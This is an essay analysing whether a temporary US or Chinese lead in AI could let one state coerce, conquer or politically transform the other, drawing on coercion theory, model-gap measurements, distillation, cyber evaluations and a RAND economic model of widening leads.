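# Could a Temporary Lead in AI Let One State Coerce or Transform a Rival?

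## The fear and the premises it needs

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Both have well-funded laboratories working on frontier systems, the best that exist at a given time, and American companies are some months ahead. A common argument in Washington and in the AI industry holds that China must not overtake the United States, because whichever country gets well ahead could dictate terms to the other or even replace its political system. That fear now bears on which chips American firms may sell abroad, how strict safety rules should be, and whether AI developers can risk slowing down.

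The fear depends on several claims, and a person can accept some and doubt others. They might believe that a lead in AI would bring military superiority but doubt that a nuclear-armed state would obey, or believe both but doubt that either government would want to run the other's country.

### How its holders put it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, set out the most detailed version of this fear in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, billions of automated scientists and engineers would make decades of progress in military technology in a few years. His model was the 1991 Gulf War, in which, by his figures, an American-led coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks,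 compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He thought that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could bring an equally large edge, which would hold even against nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve their own successors quickly (an "intelligence explosion").

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a related case in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on a new scale and to shift the balance of power among nations, and asks for policies that might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, but he made an exception for China. In a critical reply, *The Race to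 What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, recounts that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Officials have been blunter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Two days later, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, cast the US as a superhero and China as a supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" (Quaggin, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, 2026). By September, Bessent was saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China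 wins (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

Remarks like these identify the loser but not what the winner would do to it. Aschenbrenner at least describes a mechanism. Anthropic mixes worries about repression inside China, the military balance, and who writes the world's rules for AI. To judge whether the fear is sound, a reader first has to settle which of these is at issue.

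### A lead in time, a gap in capability

A lead is a length of time. If American systems reach some ability in January and Chinese systems reach it in July, the American lead is six months. A capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' systems can do on the same day. People use the two terms interchangeably, but a six-month lead produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster.

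If the follower retraces the leader's path a fixed time behind, the gap in capability is roughly the lead multiplied by the pace of progress. When systems improve by 12 points a year on some test, a six-month lead amounts to a gap of 6 points. If progress speeds up to 48 points a year and the lead stays at six months, the gap grows to 24 points. The follower then faces a much stronger opponent, though it is no further behind in time. This arithmetic is behind Aschenbrenner's claim that in an intelligence explosion, months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. When progress is slow, the same few months may hardly matter.

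Neither figure shows what the lead is in. Bauschard lists a dozen candidates, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, autonomous weapons, manufacturing, energy and computing infrastructure, and the ability to fit AI into institutions. Different countries can lead in different areas. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China runs AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. In his view, the differences that matter are those that change what one side can do to the other. He imagines a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, while American systems can neither detect the attack nor recover from it. This would give China a serious advantage regardless of its rank on a general leaderboard.

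Anthropic also divides the contest into parts, though it reaches a more alarmed conclusion. Its four fronts are the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first and treats advanced chips as the essential input to all four. But it concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. It also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a point at which one side has won for good.

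An "AI lead" can mean a lead in frontier models, chips, factories, weapons, or adoption. Better frontier models expand what software can do. A lead in chips mostly predicts better models later, though it also lets a state run many copies of current ones. Factories determine whether a state can turn a drone design into a million drones. Only weapons threaten anyone directly. Adoption determines how much of the other four reaches the economy and the army. Bauschard tests any claimed lead by asking whether the ability works outside a benchmark, survives the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and outlasts the next model release.

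### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. By his definition, a state or any other actor has one when its technology "and other advantages" put it far enough ahead to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis and observes that people who argue for racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Mateusz takes Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" to mean much the same thing.

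The advantage required is large, and its size depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The words "and other advantages" also matter. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers disagreed over whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires were an example. One thought they clearly were, since a few hundred men with better technology had twice beaten millions. Others answered that the Spaniards also had epidemics, captured rulers and large numbers of local rebels on their side. If the conquests depended on all of these, better weapons alone were not decisive.

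A state can be clearly ahead of its rivals and still fall short of Bostrom's threshold. Mateusz describes two such scenarios. In one, the United States is sure to win a war against its rivals but would suffer sizable losses, and in the other it merely bargains from a better position. It could not dictate the world's future in either case. Much of the disagreement about AI leads concerns this middle range, where one side is plainly stronger but it isn't obvious what it could achieve with that strength.

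### Four things a stronger state might do

What a state can achieve through superior strength depends on what it wants. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic distinctions in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) restates them for military officers.

Deterrence is the use of threats to stop another state from acting. During the Cold War, NATO threatened the Soviet Union with battlefield defeat and nuclear retaliation to keep it from seizing Western Europe.

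In the argument about AI, coercion usually means a threat meant to make another state do something or give something up. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this and used "coercion" for compellence and deterrence together. Biddle gives the example of the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain, France and Israel had begun military operations after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make them stop, and none of the three changed its political system.

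Conquest does not depend on the other side's decision. Schelling's chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Iraq's army did not need the emir's agreement to seize Kuwait in August 1990.

Transformation replaces or remakes another state's political system, whereas coercion may change only one of its policies. For example, after Japan surrendered in 1945, the American occupation authorities drafted a new Japanese constitution and oversaw the creation of a different kind of government.

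A state can defeat a rival's army without changing its government, as happened in Aschenbrenner's own example, the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition shattered the Iraqi army and drove it out of Kuwait, then chose to stop. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

Coercion, unlike conquest, works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. In Schelling's words, the harm must be "avoidable by accommodation". A government that drops a tariff under pressure remains in power, but a ruling party that dissolves itself gives up what it most wanted to protect, along with any means of enforcing the promises it received in return. The size of the demand therefore matters as much as the size of the threat. Biddle adds that a stake the coercer regards as limited can look quite different to the state under threat.

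### What exactly would China do?

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, the essayist Arjun Panickssery collects statements of the fear from politicians, investors and AI executives and finds that they shift between three separate claims.

On one reading of the fear, China overthrows and controls Western governments, perhaps as part of ruling the whole world. Amodei's sentence about dominating democracies by military means and Aschenbrenner's warning of world conquest both fit this reading. Most listeners understand talk of survival this way, and Panickssery thinks this fear is unfounded.

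Another reading of the fear is defeat in a cold war. Without using military force, China grows richer and more admired, and other countries copy its institutions as many have copied American ones. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Panickssery quotes, comes close to this reading when he says that the winner's values will end up in the world's AI. Anthropic's concern with who sets the rules and norms is similar.

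The remaining reading is that China makes its own regime too strong for anyone to overthrow. Panickssery found it in an earlier passage by Amodei, who wrote that autocracies equipped with AI might become extremely hard to "reform or overthrow", because rulers would no longer depend on human enforcers who sometimes refuse orders. People living in China have an understandable reason to worry about this, since a revolt that soldiers might once have joined would face machines instead. It is an odd worry for the safety of the United States, because a government can become impossible to overthrow without attacking anyone. Washington would lose the option of disabling the Chinese government, if that ever became militarily possible, and putting another in its place. Panickssery calls such a policy bellicose but coherent. Someone who holds it can fairly say that one disadvantage of losing the race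 is that the Chinese Communist Party "may defend itself", but should not describe this as a Chinese threat to topple Western governments.

The passage doesn't specify who would do the overthrowing, though the most natural reading may be that Chinese citizens would. But Amodei has also written about outside action. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him in favour of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

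### The argument in full

Several writers have tried to set out the steps from having better AI to ruling a rival. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct what they call the dominance doctrine from the writings of people who hold it. In this doctrine, AI that does AI research makes a lead impossible to catch, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage through new weapons and defences, and the leader then neutralises its opponents easily, by threat or by force. The sequence ends with the opponent's defeat, and more steps are needed before one political system rules another. Some of the earlier steps also combine two claims. When each claim is stated separately, the argument has seven premises.

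1. A lead arises. One state's AI runs ahead of the other's in some capability that matters between states.
2. The lead lasts, or the leader uses it in time. A short lead can be enough if the leader acts within it. A leader that hesitates needs a lead that persists or grows.
3. The lead becomes military power. Somebody has to turn models into weapons, defences and production, and get them to working military units.
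4. That power defeats nuclear retaliation. The leader can destroy, disable or intercept the rival's second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive a first attack and hit back, and its leaders are confident enough of this to stake their own cities on it.
5. The target yields. Its government gives in to a threat, or its resistance collapses under attack.
6. An outside power can remake the target's political system, and the new system endures.
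7. The leader wants all this, badly enough to accept the costs and the risk.

The step from capability to power is easy to overlook in this list. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to apply its AI to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. The paper describes five ways power could shift: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. Only one of these is military, and loss of control could ruin the leader.

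All seven premises depend on the leader's AI doing what the leader wants. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the difference between the dominance doctrine and the view that people will lose control of superintelligence altogether. Bauschard uses it to criticize Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, treats the same systems as obedient tools of a government.

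The conclusions people draw from an AI lead differ a good deal in how many of the premises they use.

| Outcome | What it requires | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins a concession on a minor issue | Some lead, used while it exists; a threat the target believes; a leader that wants the concession | Defeating nuclear retaliation; remaking the political system; often military power too |
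| The leader wins a concession on a vital matter, such as the rival's AI programme | A lead that outlasts the crisis; heavy military or economic pressure; a target that yields something it would normally fight for | Remaking the political system; perhaps defeating nuclear retaliation, if the pressure stays below the point where the target would use its weapons |
| The leader conquers a nuclear-armed rival | A lead, time to use it, military power, defeat of nuclear retaliation, collapse of resistance, and the will to do it | Remaking the political system |
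| The leader transforms a nuclear-armed rival by force | All seven premises | Nothing on the list |
| Other countries copy the leader's system | A lead that shows up as wealth and prestige for years | Military power; defeating nuclear retaliation; any surrender by the rival |
| A regime makes itself too strong to overthrow | AI good enough for policing and defence | A lead of any kind |

Suez illustrates the top row. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, four years before Eisenhower put pressure on it, but the bomb made no difference because nobody was going to fight a nuclear war over a halt to operations in Egypt. Bessent has made a claim of this modest kind about AI. Seth quotes him as saying that China was willing to discuss the technology "because we are ahead". He may be right, but we could infer almost nothing from that about whether either country could bring down the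 other's government.

The bottom row is a problem for people who want to race because they fear a permanent Chinese autocracy. A regime can automate its policing with year-old models, so keeping the United States ahead does not by itself prevent that. The lead would help only if Washington used it to deny Beijing the necessary chips, or to act against the Chinese government before the regime had secured itself. Acting by force again depends on every premise on the list, with America as the leader. Action from the inside, of the kind Amodei mentions, might avoid the contest with nuclear forces, but it would need its own premise about how far outsiders can steer another country's politics.

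Someone can also be nearly sure of each premise in a long argument without good reason to be sure that all of them are true. If each of the seven premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 48 per cent. For a conclusion that needs only three premises at 80 per cent each, it would be about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the method is easy to abuse, since anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough premises. The premises also depend on one another, so AI strong enough to transform an army in a year is more likely to be able to find submarines as well. And a one-in-five chance of foreign rule would be reason enough for a government to take precautions.

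The seven premises don't name a country. If China leads, they describe the fear in Washington, and if the United States leads, they describe what a planner in Beijing might reasonably fear and what some American writers hope for. A premise about physics or engineering should be equally true whichever country leads. But the premise about what the leader wants could be true of one country and not the other, as perhaps could the one about remaking a political system.

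Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that racing is wise. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that the United States could gain a decisive advantage from the claim that trying for one is its best bet, given how rivals would react. He notes that advocates tend to argue for the second and assume the first. China might respond to an American push with a matching programme or, in the extreme case, a strike to stop it, so the United States could end up stronger than China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

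## How large the lead is and what erodes it

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly two to ten months behind the best American ones. The range is wide partly because researchers tested different models on different skills, and partly because it isn't obvious which dates to measure the gap between.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), counts the days between the first time a closed model reached a given score on a common index and the release of an open-weight model with that score. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters ("weights"), while customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least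 that high 64 days earlier.

By 3 December Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with a score of 368. The 64-day lead therefore applies to one level of ability, and nobody can measure the lead at 368 until a Chinese model reaches that score. The lead also depends on which release date is used. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on 23 October, Moonshot had opened it to paying customers but had not yet published the weights. Counting from that day would shorten the lead from 64 days to 52.

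Other groups make the same kind of comparison with different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* maintains separate estimates for general ability and cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models directly. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a rival company in Beijing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looks only at hacking.

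| Source and date | Model | Ability | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, going by release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, going by release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long simulated attacks |
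| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones American. The leading American open-weight model in Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Amazon overtook Moonshot, the gap between open and closed models could shrink without any progress in China. And if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, figures for open-weight models would leave it out. CAISI avoids this problem by comparing the best publicly released models of each country.

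The choice of tests makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. CAISI saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. On a public multiple-choice science test, the model scored 91.4, close to the 92.9 of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, it scored 41.7 against Mythos Preview's 80.1. Training on public questions may explain only part of this, since a test on which every model scores above 90 leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

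Public measurements also miss models that companies haven't released, as Raschka points out. An American or Chinese laboratory may have reached a given score months before its customers saw the model. If American companies held finished models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the true lead would be two months longer than the public figures suggest. The actual delays are trade secrets. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it, so the company's skill at hacking is also partly hidden.

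In everyday use, the gap ranges from nothing to very large, depending on the task. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of business queries. For that work, a lead on the hardest problems matters little. But the newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A government comparing armies or intelligence services would care about the hard tasks, which public benchmarks measure least well.

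### How a follower catches up

A lead shrinks when a follower can cheaply acquire what the leader spent heavily to discover. Published research can have this effect. Modern language models rest on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 in a paper any competent team could read. A follower still has to find the data, work out the engineering details that the paper omits, and pay for the training.

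Even when the leader publishes nothing, the follower learns what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model. It showed that a model trained to work through problems at length did far better at mathematics and code, though OpenAI described its method only in outline. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka places 130 days behind the closed frontier. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked. It may also have learned from o1 in a more direct way, since OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model.

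Staff who change employers take another kind of knowledge with them, such as which training methods fail at large scale and which shortcuts are safe. They can't take the computers, and their knowledge goes out of date as the laboratory they left makes progress. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that people were still moving between leading laboratories and between countries, and take this as one sign that a true race had not begun. A government that thought the outcome decisive would presumably try to stop such moves.

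#### Distillation

In distillation, a trailing developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to respond the same way. This saves the developer much of the work of producing good examples and finding out which training methods yield them.

OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used distillation on its models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it less ambitious than stealing a model, since it requires only ordinary access to the leader's service, but they think it could still erode a substantial part of the lead. Cutting off access could lengthen the United States' lead considerably if Chinese laboratories owe most of their progress to distillation, but would help much less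 if they could find the same methods on their own.

A distilled model learns only from its teacher's answers to the kinds of question the follower asked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored much worse at hacking than at other things. American companies block much hacking in the versions they sell, so a company that trains on their answers would get few good examples of it. The follower also can't start distilling a model until the leader offers it to customers.

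#### Stolen and published weights

A rival that steals the leader's model weights has the same model, so the capability gap disappears, at least until the leader trains a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level can resist a well-equipped state's most determined operations. People who study the subject generally place AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Better AI might help defenders close security holes or help thieves find new ones, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which effect will be larger.

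A follower that steals the leader's model still needs chips to run it. If the leader has enough computing power to run a million copies and the follower enough for a hundred thousand, the leader gets ten times as much work done with the same model. To train a successor, the follower also needs people who understand the system, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI might supply some of that expertise. If the follower can't build the next model itself, it has to steal again to keep up.

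Publishing a model's weights lets rivals obtain them without theft, but at present this does little to erode the American lead over China because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. On Raschka's index, Ergo scored 323 to Kimi's 337, so a Chinese laboratory that downloaded Ergo would get a weaker model than one already available in China. If a Chinese company took the overall lead and kept publishing its weights, American firms could download the leading model on the day of its release and run it on their larger stock of chips. A Chinese lead would then be more fragile than an American one, provided the Chinese government still allowed such releases after recognising the advantage it was giving away.

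A company that downloads a rival's model doesn't get the rival's customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training on user feedback as an area closed laboratories could dominate, and argues that AI revenue brings in further investment.

#### Falling cost

Any given ability also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. UK AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. A follower with few chips can therefore do a lot with last year's abilities, but it can't get this year's as cheaply. On the longer simulated attacks, V4 Pro got less far than an American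 model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time.

### One level behind

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that keeping a lead of a few months would let the United States dominate its rival. They number successive levels of AI capability, with today's best systems at level 1. People who urge racing seem to imagine that at some level N the leader can dominate anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. The two philosophers think it more plausible that advantage builds up gradually. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems but fail against one slightly behind. The leader might need level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15.

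In support, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI was unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories take time to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that extra computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns. If so, each advance costs the leader more than the last, while the follower can make the same advance later for less.

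Nobody can measure these levels, and the paper offers no evidence that the necessary gap is fifteen levels rather than three. But the numbers help to show what someone who believes in a decisive lead has to assume. If each level takes three months, a leader one level ahead has a three-month lead, while a fifteen-level gap requires a lead of almost four years. To open that gap with only a three-month lead, the leader would have to advance one level every six days.

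Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may find that pace plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no government would hold the advantage. That risk gives the leader a good reason to hesitate, but it does little to reassure the rival.

### Small gaps in cyber operations

Hacking is the best example of how a close follower can still be unsafe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) records that when Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot said it was comparable to the best American models. Raschka later put it 95 days behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it much worse at hacking than the newest American models. One part of the test gave each model a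 flawed version of the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for the flaw, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. The Decoder reports that, of 41 such flaws, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

A modest difference in skill can produce a result like this because an attack fails if any essential step fails. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time and couldn't retry would complete the attack in about 72 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it would do so in about 19 per cent. Real models can retry, so these figures exaggerate the effect. A state might also need only one success. An intruder that gets into a rival's command network in March may still be there in September, even if the rival's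 own AI could by then have blocked the break-in.

A country with the second-best AI can still do serious damage, and the leader has networks to protect too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the model it placed six to seven months behind on cyber ability, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. UK AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders and none of the security tools of a well-guarded target, so success against them is weak evidence of how well an AI could break into hardened military systems.

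The cyber evidence therefore weakens the capability-level argument but does not overturn it. A small lead may allow a damaging surprise attack in one domain, but to control a rival, the leader would have to repeat that success across many systems while the rival repairs them, disconnects them and retaliates.

### The lead over time

Estimates disagree on whether the lead is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models on a single index, found that their lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. UK AISI also found that the gap in cyber ability shrank, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. But the LessWrong post found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025, and Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

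Extrapolating from any of these trend lines is risky. In June 2026 the company Doubleword, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), fitted a line to the shrinking gap and projected that it would reach zero on about that date. On the day, Raschka counted a gap of 93 days. Amodei's estimate has held up better. Axios reports that in May he put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and presents Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how fast Chinese models were advancing. Epoch AI's October figure and the joint test of K3 both suggest that he was about right or slightly overstated the US lead.

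The American lead has persisted over these two years without growing much. It is shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure, or the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. Unless the gap between unreleased models is much larger than the gap between public ones, Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his other claim, that a lead of a few months would be enough during an intelligence explosion.

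The measurements offer little guidance about that case because they come from a period when followers had time to copy. It takes months to collect a rival's answers, train on them and release the result. If the leader's progress became several times faster and copying did not, each copy would be much further out of date when it was finished. There are already signs that progress can be uneven. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026 and warned that its estimate for GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open models would reproduce them. It also found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

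Faster progress could also help the follower if its AI speeds up copying and research as much as the leader's does. But the leader can make copying harder by keeping its best systems for its own researchers. Outsiders could not then distil those systems or test them to see how far ahead they were.

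## When a lead would grow instead of closing

Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to about 3.5 points, but if progress were ten times faster, the same lead would amount to about 35.

This calculation holds the lead fixed at three months. The lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. For that to happen, the leader needs something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same point, such as more chips, more money or better-kept secrets. AI that speeds up research is not enough, because the follower will have equally good AI three months later and can speed up too.

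### AI that improves AI

AI researchers propose changes to how a model works or learns, write the code, run experiments and keep what helps. If AI could do all of this, a laboratory could run thousands of copies day and night. Each improved model would be a better researcher, creating a feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion.

A lead would grow only if each improvement sped up research by more than it increased the work needed for the next one. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to double the efficiency of its software, which also doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next takes four and a half months, the one after that takes less than three and a half, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, the next takes nine months, and progress slows down even though the researchers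 are twice as productive.

The time experiments take also limits how much AI could speed up research. If a test run occupies a data centre for three weeks, a cleverer researcher can't make it finish sooner. If running experiments took up half of all research time and nobody could shorten them, automating everything else would at most double the pace of research. AI might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but it would still need chips to run them.

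Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that developers were increasingly using AI to speed up work on new models. It gave no figure for AI's share of the research or for the resulting gain in speed, and one can't be inferred from the other. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast, but at 50 per cent it would go only twice as fast.

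Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that fully automating AI research could make software progress three to six times faster. If scores on Epoch's index rose faster by the same factor, a three-month lead would equal roughly 10 to 21 points. Laboratories have not yet fully automated AI research, and the estimate does not cover how much of the gain the leader could keep to itself.

### A model of leads that widen

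Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, has worked out what would have to be true for an economic lead to feed on itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the title phrase for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer compete. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, through five gaps between them:

- T, technology: how good each side's AI is.
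- D, deployment: how much of each economy's work AI does.
- H, hardware: chips, data centres and the power to run them.
- K, capital: buildings, machinery and other assets not specific to AI, per person.
- Y, income per person.

Each gap is a logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of zero means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With the notation slightly simplified, these equations link the gaps:

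- Rate of change of T = φ + aT + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)
- Rate of change of D = ξ + bD + ρT − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)
- Rate of change of H = ψ + cH + μY
- Rate of change of K = δ × (Y − K)
- Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. Whether each gap grows or closes on its own depends on a, b and c. If a is negative, technology spreads and the gap closes. If a is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

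The other symbols describe how one gap affects another. A leader that uses its AI more widely learns from the experience (β), and better AI has more uses (ρ). Deployment slows when it outruns the available hardware (τ), but a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). Ordinary capital follows income at a speed set by δ. Sytsma also runs a version in which capital adjusts at once, so Y equals T + D. When hardware is short, H replaces D in the income equation.

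#### When the gaps grow

Once the head start is over, and with plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps shrink only if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. Here ab measures how quickly the gaps would fade by themselves, and βρ measures how strongly each gap widens the other.

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show how gaps can close or grow. In the one he calls a scaling wall, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The gaps close because ab, at 0.0625, is larger than βρ, at 0.005. In his development flywheel, a and b are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. That makes ab 0.04 and βρ 0.81, so the gaps grow, even though each would fade without the other's effect on it.

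Suppose T, D and H all start at 0.25, which puts the leader 28 per cent ahead on each and is roughly what a six-month head start produces in these cases. Against the scaling wall, T changes by (−0.25 × 0.25) + (0.05 × 0.25) = −0.05 a year, so it shrinks at a rate of about a fifth of its size a year. In the flywheel with plentiful hardware, T changes by (−0.2 × 0.25) + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.175 a year, so it grows at a rate of 70 per cent a year. After two years at that rate, the leader's AI would be about 2.8 times as good as the follower's.

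In practice, the flywheel soon runs short of chips, and the leader's learning then depends on H instead of D. With fast-moving capital, the gaps still grow if βμ is greater than a(c + μ). In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and c is −0.2, so βμ is 0.09 and a(c + μ) is 0.02. The gaps therefore keep growing, but their long-run growth rate drops from 70 per cent a year to about 15 per cent. The chip shortage slows the leader but doesn't let the follower catch up, because the leader's extra income buys more of the scarce chips.

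#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. In 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's growth rate to exceed the follower's by about 26 percentage points a year. At a hundredfold income gap, a leader that put 10 per cent of its income into hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

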